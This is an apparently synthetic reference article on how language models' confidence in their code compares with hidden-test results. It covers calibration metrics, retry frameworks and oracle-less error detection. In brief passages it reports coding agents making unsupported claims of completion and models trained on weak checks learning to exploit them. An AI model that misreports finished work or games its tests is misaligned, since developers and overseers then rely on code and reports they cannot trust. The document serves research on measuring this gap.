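# Overconfidence gaps in code generation: what language models believe about their code and what hidden tests show

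## What is compared, and how the gap is scored

An overconfidence gap in code generation occurs when a language model, or the software built around it, treats more of its programs as correct than actually pass tests the model has not seen. The gap matters because developers and automated pipelines use a model's confidence, or its report that a task is finished, to decide which code to check and which to use unchecked.

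The first problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises that OpenAI published in 2021, shows how a gap can arise. It asks for a function that takes a list of numbers and a threshold and returns True if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. The task description includes two examples. The answer is False for the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 with a threshold of 0.5, and True for 1.0, 2.8, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0 with a threshold of 0.3. Suppose a program compares each number only with the next one in the list. The program is short and reads well, and it gets both examples right because 2.8 and 3.0 happen to be adjacent. It then passes five of the seven further tests used to grade it. On the list 1.0, 2.0, 5.9, 4.0, 5.0 with a threshold of 0.95, it wrongly returns False because 4.0 sits between the close pair, 5.9 and 5.0. It also fails on a list in which 2.0 occurs twice,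 several places apart.

Models do make this mistake. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) shows two programs that the open model CodeLlama wrote for the same task. One compares all pairs of elements, and the other compares only adjacent pairs. CodeLlama gave the tokens (the fragments of text a model writes in) about the same average probability in both programs.

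### Tests, oracles and benchmarks

The two examples in the HumanEval description are public tests, which are inputs with their correct outputs that come with the task and that the model may read or run. The other seven are hidden tests, which the evaluator does not show the model and uses only to grade the finished program. A model may still have seen hidden tests in training, because HumanEval's tests are in a file that anyone can download. Many systems also rely on "own tests", which the model writes for itself while it works. A model that assumed close numbers are always next to each other could easily write own tests based on the same assumption, and the faulty program would pass those too.

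Every test needs a test oracle, which determines whether the output for a given input is right. In the HumanEval exercise, the oracle is a list of expected answers. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) generated hundreds of new inputs per task, ran a reference solution on each, and compared its output with the output of the model's program. Some of HumanEval's reference solutions turned out to be wrong. When a model writes its own tests, the oracle is usually the model's prediction of the correct output, which is much less independent of the code being tested.

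Hidden tests can also be weak. Liu and colleagues show a program ChatGPT wrote for another HumanEval task, which is to return a sorted list of the elements two lists share. The program sorts the shared elements but then converts them to a set, and Python sets keep no order. It passed all the original tests because the small sets in them happened to come out in ascending order. An added test, with [6, 8, 1] as both lists, exposed the error. Weak hidden tests inflate the measured pass rate, so they make the overconfidence gap look smaller than it is.

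The usual score is pass@1, which *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) defines as the fraction of problems for which the model generates a program that passes all the tests. A program that passes five of seven tests gets no credit.

For changes to an existing code base, graders split the tests into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the change and must pass afterwards; they check that the change does what was requested. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must still pass afterwards; they check that the change broke nothing. A coding agent, meaning a model that edits files, runs commands and decides when a task is done, can often run pass-to-pass tests that are already in the repository, but the fail-to-pass tests stay hidden.

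Which tests an agent can see affects its score. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares a run in which the tests of earlier requests, which serve as pass-to-pass tests for the next one, were visible with a run in which they were hidden. GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 scored 4 to 5 percentage points higher when the tests were visible. The visible tests caught regressions and also revealed names, function signatures and conventions that the next request relied on. Without that information, an agent can fail because of a name alone, even if its logic is sound. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents add features to software in successive stages, 1,304 stages failed the hidden fail-to-pass tests. In 236 of these, the hidden tests did not compile against the agent's code, most often because of a mismatched interface, such as a missing symbol or a wrong parameter type.

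Six benchmarks recur in research on these gaps. HumanEval+ keeps HumanEval's 164 tasks, in which the model completes a function from its signature and a short description, but raises the average number of tests per task from about ten to 764. MBPP+ likewise adds tests to MBPP's introductory programming problems, and has 378 problems in the version that Rathnasuriya and Yang used. BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python tasks that require the model to use existing software libraries, 139 in all. LiveCodeBench collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. It shows the model the problem statement with example tests and grades the code on unseen ones, with about 17 tests per problem. Each problem has a release date, so an evaluator can leave out any that a model could have seen in training.

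The remaining two benchmarks involve whole repositories. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent receives a real issue from an open-source Python project and must write a patch that resolves it. Professional developers checked how well the description and tests define each of the 500 tasks. SWE-bench Pro requires larger patches, averaging 107 lines across 4.1 files. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported that frontier models then solved only 23% to 44% of its tasks. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) notes that benchmarks of this type test how agents iterate with feedback from running code, whereas HumanEval and MBPP require a single step. An agent finishing a SWE-bench task may therefore base its confidence on a lot of evidence that a model answering a HumanEval question doesn't have.

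### What stands in for a belief

Evaluators measure the gap by comparing a model's "belief" that its code is right with the code's pass rate. Researchers have used at least five measures of that belief, and they are not interchangeable.

Token confidence is the probability that the model assigned to the text it emitted. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) compute it both as the mean of a program's token probabilities and as their product. For a program of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, the mean is 0.95 and the product is about 0.00004. Both numbers measure how predictable the text was to the model, which is not, on its face, an estimate of the chance that the program passes its tests.

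A stated probability is the model's answer when asked how likely the code is to be correct. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026), the model writes code and then, in a separate call, returns a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that the code is functionally correct. Spiess and colleagues also try a true-or-false question and take the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. Kaddour and colleagues ask a separate agent before, during and after the work. This agent runs on the same underlying model but has its own prompt and read-only access to the repository, so they measure one instance's estimate of another instance's success.

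Confidence can also be measured by agreement among samples. The model attempts the same task many times, and the more the attempts agree, the higher the confidence. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe the usual form of this method in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Siddiq and colleagues use a variant in which they take 20 samples per task and set the confidence to the share that passes the tests. This score deserves some caution because it is perfectly calibrated by construction, gives all 20 programs the same rating, and requires the test results that a confidence score is supposed to predict.

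A model's decisions can reveal how confident it is even when it states no probability. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models contracts for programming tasks that paid one dollar for success and cost one dollar for failure. If the probability of success is p, accepting is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so a risk-neutral model should accept only when it thinks p is above one half. A decision to submit code also indicates confidence, but less exactly, because the payoffs are seldom explicit. In many systems, a framework makes this decision rather than the model. A framework is a fixed procedure around a model for planning, writing, testing and repairing code, and in these systems it accepts a program as soon as the public tests pass.

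The least precise signal of confidence is a sentence claiming success. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build other agents to specification, and they list unsupported claims of completion among the recurring failures. To score such a claim, an evaluator has to treat it as a probability at or near 1.

None of these signals necessarily reflects an inner conviction. Siddiq and colleagues caution that a stated number may reflect linguistic bias instead of real uncertainty. The number also changes with the wording of the request. In one case from Kaddour and colleagues, an agent asked to judge whether a patch for the OpenLibrary project was correct gave it 85%, while an agent told to look for bugs gave the same patch 25%. The patch failed. Neither number is clearly the model's "real" confidence, but a developer could have acted on either, so their accuracy is worth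 measuring.

### Measures of calibration and discrimination

Take N programs. Let pᵢ be the confidence in program i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the program passes all the hidden tests and 0 if it does not. The stated-confidence gap is the average difference between the two:

gap = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

The gap is mean confidence minus pass rate. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence. Siddiq et al. call this quantity the "Overconfidence Gap", while Barkan et al. and Kaddour et al. call it overconfidence. The same subtraction works for token confidence or any other score between 0 and 1.

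To illustrate all the measures, suppose an agent produces ten patches. It gives five of them a confidence of 0.9 and the other five 0.6, and two patches in each group pass. Mean confidence is 0.75 and the pass rate is 0.4, so the gap is 0.35.

A gap of zero can conceal large errors that cancel, as when a model rates its good programs too low and its bad ones too high. Calibration is the stricter requirement that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies at every level: of the programs rated 0.9, nine in ten should pass, and of those rated 0.6, six in ten. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. The evaluator sorts the programs into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and averages the absolute errors of the bins, weighting each by the number n of programs in it:

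ECE = Σ over bins of (n/N) × |pass rate in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

In the example, confidence exceeds the pass rate by 0.5 for the patches rated 0.9 and by 0.2 for those rated 0.6. Each bin holds half the patches, so the ECE is the average of these two errors, 0.35. It equals the gap because confidence is too high in both bins. Siddiq and colleagues read such an equality as a sign of pure overconfidence.

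ECE has known weaknesses. The result depends on where the bins fall, and averaging can hide severe errors among the most confident predictions, which people are most likely to act on. *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) makes this case using models that classify code as defective or vulnerable, but ECE is calculated the same way for models that write code. Another weakness, which Spiess and colleagues stress, is that always predicting the overall pass rate gives an ECE of about zero.

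The Brier score avoids that trap by scoring each program separately. It is the mean squared error of the probabilities:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A rating of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total when the patch passes and 0.81 when it fails; a rating of 0.6 adds 0.16 or 0.36. The total for the ten patches is 3.85, which averages to a Brier score of 0.385. For comparison, always guessing the overall pass rate r gives a score of r × (1 − r). Here that is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the agent would have scored better by rating every patch 0.4.

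The Brier skill score puts the comparison into one number:

skill = 1 − (Brier score ÷ [r × (1 − r)])

The Brier skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts that do no better than always guessing the base rate, and has no lower limit. The example scores about −0.60. Small positive values can still be respectable. Spiess and colleagues note that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. Some correction of this kind is necessary because the Brier score for always guessing the base rate depends on the pass rate. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure*, CodeLlama solved 6.5% of BigCodeBench. Always guessing 6.5% there gives a Brier score of 0.061, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge of any individual program.

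Discrimination is a separate property: how well the confidence scores rank passing programs above failing ones, whatever their average level. The standard measure is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen passing program has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (all pairs of one passing and one failing program)

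Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The four passing and six failing patches form 24 pairs. The passing patch has the higher rating in six pairs, the failing patch does in another six, and the other twelve are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (6 + 6) ÷ 24 = 0.5. The agent's ratings of 0.9 and 0.6 contain no information about which patches are more likely to pass.

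Two other sets of ratings for the same ten patches show how far the measures can come apart.

| Ratings | Gap | ECE | Brier score | Skill score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five and 0.6 for five, two passing in each group | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.385 | −0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 for the four that pass, 0.85 for the six that fail | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.43 | −0.81 | 1 |

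Rating every patch 0.4 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the user decide which patch to trust. The ratings in the bottom row are the worst of the three by every measure except AUROC, but a user who knew to accept only patches rated above 0.9 would never accept a wrong one. Finding that threshold would require past results. ECE also depends on how the ratings are binned. Merging the bottom row's two ratings into one wide bin lowers the ECE from 0.53 to 0.49, though no rating has changed.

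Real studies have more than ten patches, but often not many more. When Kaddour and colleagues asked GPT-5.2-Codex to predict, before starting, whether it would succeed on each of 100 tasks, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.75. A sample of that size is large enough to establish a gap of 30 or 40 points, but barely large enough to distinguish a useful ranking from a random one.

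With agents, it also matters whether the probability refers to a single step or the whole run. Lin and colleagues show that an agent can be well calibrated at each step without being well calibrated for the run as a whole. Suppose a task takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent correctly gives each a 0.9 chance. The run's chance of success still depends on how the failures are spread across runs. If the steps fail independently, the run succeeds about 35% of the time. If the failures all occur in the same runs, it succeeds 90% of the time, and if no two failures occur in the same run, it never succeeds.

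### Two quantities with one name

The term "overconfidence gap" also has a meaning that involves no probabilities. In *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (Silva and Perera, 2026), it is the share of problems on which a program passes the public tests but fails the hidden ones. A system that accepts such a program because it passed the public tests makes a false acceptance. "Overconfidence" here describes the acceptance rule, and the model may never have expressed any confidence.

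A system can make false acceptances even when its stated-confidence gap is zero. Suppose a model writes one program for each of 100 problems. Seventy programs pass the public tests, and 50 of those also pass the hidden tests. The other 30 programs fail both. After the public tests run, the model states its probability that each program is correct, giving 0 for each of the 30 that failed and 5/7 (about 0.71) for each of the 70 that passed. Its mean confidence and the hidden-test pass rate are both 0.5, so the gap is zero, and the ECE is also zero. But a framework that accepts every program that passes the public tests still accepts the 20 that fail the hidden tests.

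The stated-confidence gap can also be large when there are no false acceptances. Suppose 50 of the 100 programs are wrong, and every wrong one fails at least one public test. The model, which cannot run the tests, states 0.9 for all 100. The stated-confidence gap is then 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, although the public tests reject every wrong program. A finding about one quantity is therefore weak evidence about the other unless a study measures both.

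The percentage of false acceptances depends on the denominator. The 20 in the first example are 20% of all problems, the kind of share that Silva and Perera plot. They are 29% of the programs that passed the public tests. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this conditional form and finds that between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed all visible functional and security tests failed hidden ones, depending on the method. The same 20 are 40% of the 50 wrong programs, which is the false-acceptance rate, the probability that a wrong program passes a given set of tests. The share of all problems can be low because the model is poor, since a model whose programs never pass a public test has no false acceptances.

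A drop from visible to hidden results can have causes other than a system tailoring its code to the tests it could see. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, lists harder hidden cases, differences in scoring and execution noise among the possibilities. Where a fixed reference design exists, the benchmark measures how much that design's score drops on the same split and checks whether the agents' scores drop more. On a task about multistorey concrete buildings, the agents' gap exceeded that of the best-known designs by 0.107 in reward, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.187. About half of this excess was associated with building size, which has more weight in the hidden set. Accepting a wrong program is an error whatever the cause, but a remedy for overfitting will do little about a drop caused by harder hidden cases.

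## Theory: why a gap should be expected

Both kinds of overconfidence gap can arise in a model with no unusual fault. The stated-confidence gap plausibly comes from training, which does little to match a model's confidence to what its code does when run. False acceptances occur because weak tests let some wrong programs through, and a system that retries until the tests pass accepts more of them.

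### What training rewards

A language model is first trained to predict text. The training loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the model lowers its loss by giving high probability to whatever usually comes next. Loops that compare each number with its neighbour and loops over all pairs are both common in real code, so both are likely continuations of the HumanEval task about close numbers, although only the loop over all pairs is right. Rathnasuriya and Yang describe a mismatch between token confidence, which reflects the probability of each writing decision, and correctness, which depends on how the finished program behaves.

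Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that text prediction leads to errors even if the training data contain none. They compare generating a valid text with the easier job of judging whether a given text is valid. Any model can do the judging if one counts a text as valid whenever the model's probability for it exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible but erroneous texts. The judge faces an even mix of valid training texts and random errors. For any base model, meaning one that has only been through text prediction,

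error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures how far the model's total probability for texts above the threshold departs from their true frequency. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time, errors outnumber valid texts a hundred to one, and δ is 0.01, the model must produce errors at least 38% of the time. Training pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise the model could reduce its loss by rescaling those probabilities. A base model can therefore be calibrated in this sense and still make many errors. But this calibration concerns how often texts occur, at a single threshold, and doesn't make a program's token confidence equal to its chance of passing hidden tests.

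How well the argument fits code depends on what a program requires the model to know. In the earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived a lower bound on errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern predicts. They found no statistical reason for text prediction to cause errors on systematic facts such as arithmetic. Code involves both kinds of fact. An option name in a little-used library is close to an arbitrary fact, whereas the need to compare all pairs follows from the task description. Mistakes of logic more likely come from other causes that Kalai and colleagues list, including a model that represents the problem poorly, a request unlike the training data, and errors in that data.

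Later training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but the usual grading discourages this. Under pass-or-fail grading, a program with probability p of passing earns p points on average, and "I don't know" earns none. Submitting is therefore better whenever p is above zero, however small. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade this way, including SWE-bench. They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for submitting is then

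p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p exceeds t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. The one-dollar contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered correspond to t = 0.5.

The training argument predicts that wrong programs will often have token confidence close to that of right ones, and that models tuned for benchmark scores will submit code they have little chance of getting right. It doesn't predict how large the stated-confidence gap will be, or even that it will be positive. Pass-or-fail grading can explain why a model submits a guess, but not how confident it says it is, because the same program gets the same pass@1 whether the model rates it 0.4 or 0.9. There is some evidence that later training can damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning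 and less so afterwards, though judging code is a different task.

Reinforcement learning on test results rewards the behaviour of the whole program, which addresses part of the mismatch, but the reward is only as good as the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) warn in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that models trained on feedback from imperfect checks may learn to exploit the checks' weaknesses.

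### How weak tests inflate apparent reliability

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a task is correct, and let b be the false-acceptance rate of the tests. Assume for now that the tests are valid, so that every correct program passes. An accepted program is either correct, which happens with probability p, or wrong and undetected, which happens with probability (1 − p)b. Therefore

P(correct | accepted) = p ÷ [p + (1 − p)b]

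With p = 0.4 and b = 0.3, 58% of programs pass the tests, and 69% of those are correct. A developer who treats passing as proof of correctness would put the success rate at 58% when it is 40%, a gap of 18 percentage points.

Now suppose a framework discards each program that fails and tries again, up to k attempts. An attempt fails the tests only if it is wrong and the tests catch it, which has probability q = (1 − p)(1 − b), or 0.42 in the example. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability q^k, so the framework accepts a program for a share 1 − q^k of tasks. It accepts a correct program on attempt j if the first j − 1 attempts fail and the next is correct, which has probability q^(j−1) × p. Adding these up over the k attempts gives

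share accepted and correct = p(1 − q^k) ÷ (1 − q)

| Maximum attempts | Accepted | Accepted and correct | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 40.0% | 18.0 |
| 2 | 82.4% | 56.8% | 25.6 |
| 3 | 92.6% | 63.9% | 28.7 |
| 5 | 98.7% | 68.1% | 30.6 |
| No limit | 100% | 69.0% | 31.0 |

Five attempts raise the share of tasks with a correct program from 40% to 68.1%. They also raise the share of tasks where the framework accepts a wrong program by 12.6 points, so the gap widens from 18 to about 31 points. The share of accepted programs that are correct stays at 69% however many attempts the framework makes, because each attempt has the same chance of each outcome.

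Iyengar (2026) proves a more general version of this result in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* and calls the limit a precision ceiling. His formula also covers a system that generates all its programs at once and picks one at random from those that pass. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that many studies of repeated sampling assumed an accurate check, and that this assumption fails when, for example, unit tests miss edge cases.

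Stroebl and colleagues point out that a weaker model cannot catch up by retrying if a stronger model's success rate on a single attempt is above the weaker model's ceiling. In the example, a model that is right 75% of the time on its first try stays ahead of the retrying system no matter how many attempts that system makes.

The same tests are also less trustworthy when the model is weak. With b fixed at 0.3, an accepted program is correct 93% of the time if p is 0.8, but only 27% of the time if p is 0.1. In practice b also depends on the model. Iyengar finds that wrong programs from more capable models pass the tests more often on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and the contest benchmark CodeContests, presumably because those programs fail on fewer inputs. A false-acceptance rate measured on one model's programs may therefore be too low for a better model.

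### Relaxing the assumptions

The derivation assumes valid tests, equally hard tasks and a single false-acceptance rate for all wrong programs. None of these assumptions is very realistic, and relaxing any of them can make the gap larger. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the average p at 0.4.

| Case | Accepted, one attempt | Accepted and correct, one attempt | Accepted, five attempts | Accepted and correct, five attempts | Gap after five, in points |
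|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 58% | 40% | 98.7% | 68.1% | 30.6 |
| Tests reject 20% of correct programs | 50% | 32% | 96.9% | 62.0% | 34.9 |
| p is 0.8 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest | 58% | 40% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 45.1 |
| Half the wrong programs always pass | 79% | 40% | 99.96% | 50.6% | 49.3 |

**Tests that reject correct code.** *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, notes that unit tests can produce false rejections as well as false acceptances. If a correct program passes with probability τ, the ceiling becomes τp ÷ [τp + (1 − p)b]. Stroebl and colleagues regard false rejections as a minor problem for a check that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a proof checker, because the system can try again. With weak tests, trying again is risky because the replacement may be a wrong program that passes. At τ = 0.8, the ceiling falls from 69%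 to 64%. If τ equals b, passing the tests is no evidence of correctness.

**Tasks of unequal difficulty.** Suppose the model solves half the tasks 80% of the time and never solves the others. The totals after one attempt are the same as before. Nearly all acceptances on the easy tasks happen within two attempts, but on the impossible tasks each further attempt gives a wrong program another chance to pass. Retrying now lowers the share of accepted programs that are correct, from 69% after one attempt to 51% after five.

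Stroebl and colleagues observed this pattern on HumanEval+. False acceptances became more common as the number of attempts rose, which they traced to a split between easy and hard tasks. This split also explains why stopping early can be best. If all tasks were equally hard, each accepted program would have the same expected value, so a system should either keep trying indefinitely or never start. In the original example, trying is worthwhile as long as the harm from a wrong program is less than about 2.2 times the benefit of a correct one. When difficulty varies, later acceptances have lower expected value. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm from a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models, even with free computation.

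An average success rate can therefore greatly overstate how much retries help. In Iyengar's example from mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The measured rates for individual problems imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

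**Tests and programs based on the same misreading.** Using a single rate b assumes that what the tests miss is unrelated to the program's mistakes, which is doubtful when the same model writes both. If the model's tests use only lists whose close numbers are adjacent, every program that wrongly compares only adjacent numbers will pass, and adding more tests of the same kind won't catch the error. The last row of the table shows a case like this.

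The model could also write a test with a wrong expected answer. For the list 1.0, 5.0, 1.1 and a threshold of 0.5, the test might give False as the expected answer, because neither adjacent pair is close. The correct program returns True and fails the test, while the adjacent-only program passes. A framework that requires code to pass this test will reject every correct program or "repair" it until it contains the same mistake as the test.

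Repeated checks by different models can have a similar problem, since extra checks help to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of wrong answers on the MATH-500 benchmark are accepted by at least six of eight models acting as judges. He proves that a majority vote lowers the precision ceiling whenever it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones.

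### Ambiguity in test-driven generation

Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, study what a model can learn by running its own tests. In their setup, the user has a particular algorithm in mind, but the model sees only an incomplete description of it. The model writes a program and a test suite, runs them together, and uses the report to write a new pair. The true reward is 1 if the program implements the intended algorithm and 0 otherwise. Menet and colleagues split this reward into an observable part, the share of the model's own tests that pass, and a hidden part, the true reward minus that share. When a wrong program passes all the model's tests, the observable part is 1 and the hidden part is −1.

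They treat the model as a Thompson sampler, a decision-maker that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one given the evidence so far. Regret is the amount by which a chosen program falls short of the best possible one. Over T rounds,

expected total regret ≤ β√(T × Γ) + T × Δ

Γ measures the model's total uncertainty about the results of running code, and β is a constant that grows slowly with the number of possible program-and-test pairs. Dividing by T gives the average per round, β√(Γ/T) + Δ. If Γ levels off, running more code shrinks the square-root term towards zero as the model learns how the language and its libraries behave, but it doesn't shrink Δ. Δ is the loss that remains when the model can predict every test result but must still infer what the user wants from the description alone.

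To estimate Δ, Menet and colleagues compared ten rounds of feedback from the model's own tests with ten rounds of feedback from the tests used for grading. With Qwen3-235B, the final pass rate was higher under grading-test feedback by 30.7 percentage points on the hard subset of BigCodeBench and 16.1 points on a set of quantum-programming tasks, but about the same on LeetCode problems. LeetCode descriptions usually include example inputs and outputs. When they added test descriptions with examples to the quantum tasks, own-test feedback improved the pass rate over the first round by 7.1 points, up from 3.2. In a separate comparison on SWE-bench Verified with MiniMax-M2.7, the estimate of Δ was 5.3 points.

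These estimates probably reflect more than ambiguity. A model that sees the grading tests can fit its code to them, so a higher score doesn't show that it understood the task. The model's skill at writing tests also matters. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 gained almost nothing from their own tests on the same three sets of function-level tasks, including LeetCode, and Menet and colleagues attribute this to poor tests.

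The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. It requires the observable and hidden parts of the reward to be independent, but the hidden part is defined as a remainder, so its possible values depend on the test results. It can be −1 only when all the tests pass and +1 only when none do. Menet and colleagues describe the result as a stylised account of model behaviour, since real models only approximate Thompson sampling. The central point does not depend on the theorem. If two algorithms fit the description equally well, running code cannot show which one the user meant.

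The same paper analyses systems that generate many programs and test suites, then use the suites to choose a program. A strict rule counts only the suites that a program passes completely, while a softer rule averages the share of tests passed. The softer rule usually chose better programs. On the quantum tasks, it raised GPT-OSS-120B's pass rate from 42.0% for a random choice to 54.1%, compared with 48.5% for the strict rule. Under the strict rule, one bad test can make a correct program fail a whole suite, so the scores are much noisier. Averaging reduces that noise, but it cannot correct an error that most of the suites share.

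### Disagreement as evidence of error

A system can also look for errors without any expected answers. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, sample several programs for one task, run them on the same inputs and compare the outputs. They define incoherence as the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a random input. Error is the probability that one sampled program gives the wrong output on a random input. They prove that

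incoherence ≤ 2 × error

If two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, so the probability of disagreement (the incoherence) is at most the sum of their error probabilities. These are equal, so an incoherence of 10% means that the error probability is at least 5%.

The result assumes independent samples, inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, and exactly one right output for each input. Under these assumptions, disagreement between two programs always means that at least one is wrong. If a task allows several right answers, such as a list in any order, two correct programs can disagree.

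Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement among the programs revealed 66% of the HumanEval tasks and 69% of the MBPP tasks on which a model made any errors. It showed that at least one program was wrong, but not which one. On tasks where the programs never disagreed, the average error was still 5% on HumanEval and 19% on MBPP, compared with 11% and 30% over all tasks.

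The inequality puts no upper limit on error, because programs can agree on a wrong output. Suppose a share w of a model's programs contain the adjacent-only mistake, the rest are correct, and the two versions differ on 20% of inputs. The error is 0.2w. Two programs disagree only if exactly one has the mistake and the input exposes it, so the incoherence is 0.2 × 2w(1 − w).

| Programs with the mistake | Error | Incoherence |
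|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 18% | 3.6% |
| 100% | 20% | 0% |

Incoherence is the same whether 10% or 90% of the programs are wrong, and it is zero when they all make the same mistake. A model that consistently misreads a task therefore has the same incoherence as one that consistently solves it.

Results for individual models fit this account. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi et al., 2025), an extended version of the same paper, reports that disagreement revealed 94% of the MBPP tasks with errors for Llama 3 8B, but only 40% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Claude made fewer errors overall (27% against 40%), but its programs rarely disagreed. On tasks with no disagreement, its average error was 22%, compared with 15% for Llama. Some of these errors may come from the benchmark, since an ambiguous description or a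 wrong reference solution can make a reasonable answer count as an error.

More varied sampling helps. Raising GPT-4o's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection on MBPP from 54% to 81%. But varied sampling cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Samples from another model might, and the same proof shows that two models disagree at a rate no higher than the sum of their error rates. Adding a second model helps only if the two fail in different ways. In Iyengar's mathematics data, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80.

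## Token probabilities of passing and failing programs

If training rewards likely text, wrong programs should often have token confidence close to that of right ones. Researchers test this by recording the probabilities a model assigns as it writes programs, running the programs against hidden tests, and comparing those that pass with those that fail. The results mostly support this prediction. Mean token confidence is usually far above the pass rate, and it separates passing from failing programs only weakly. For some models and tasks, the probabilities of the least certain tokens separate them better than the mean does.

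### GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2

In early 2024, Spiess and colleagues measured the token confidence of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older code model Codex, and the open model CodeGen2-16B. The models wrote whole functions for HumanEval and MBPP, completed lines in 1,988 functions from 50 open-source Python projects, and repaired single-line bugs.

Token probabilities were clearly overconfident for line completion. Only 52% of completions with a mean token probability above 0.9 passed the project's tests. The overall pass rate was lower, at 29% to 33% depending on the model, so mean token probability was still somewhat useful for ranking completions. The test results were also somewhat noisy. Nearly 7% of GPT-3.5's completions that exactly matched the original line failed, because some tests depended on network conditions or the order in which they ran.

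Multiplying the token probabilities instead of averaging them can turn overconfidence into underconfidence. The product for a whole function is close to zero, so its ECE is roughly the pass rate. For GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, the ECE was 0.63 and the pass rate was 65%. On single lines, which have fewer tokens to multiply, the ECE was 0.15. Before Spiess and colleagues rescaled them, neither the mean nor the product did better on any task than always guessing the overall pass rate.

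### Confidence in four newer open models

In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure*, Rathnasuriya and Yang later studied CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, OpenCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder in more detail. Each model wrote one program for each of 1,682 tasks from HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. The models are small by current standards, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but their weights are public, so the researchers could read every token probability and internal state. Outsiders cannot repeat the full study on the many commercial models that do not expose these. The programs are also short and written in one attempt, unlike the work of a coding agent that runs tests as it goes.

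| Benchmark | Model | Pass rate | Mean token confidence, passing | Mean token confidence, failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | CodeLlama | 34.1% | 0.962 | 0.956 |
| HumanEval+ | DeepSeek-Coder | 70.1% | 0.951 | 0.943 |
| HumanEval+ | OpenCoder | 78.0% | 0.956 | 0.948 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder | 71.3% | 0.947 | 0.935 |
| MBPP+ | CodeLlama | 46.0% | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| MBPP+ | DeepSeek-Coder | 66.1% | 0.944 | 0.938 |
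| MBPP+ | OpenCoder | 71.2% | 0.924 | 0.922 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-Coder | 65.9% | 0.901 | 0.881 |
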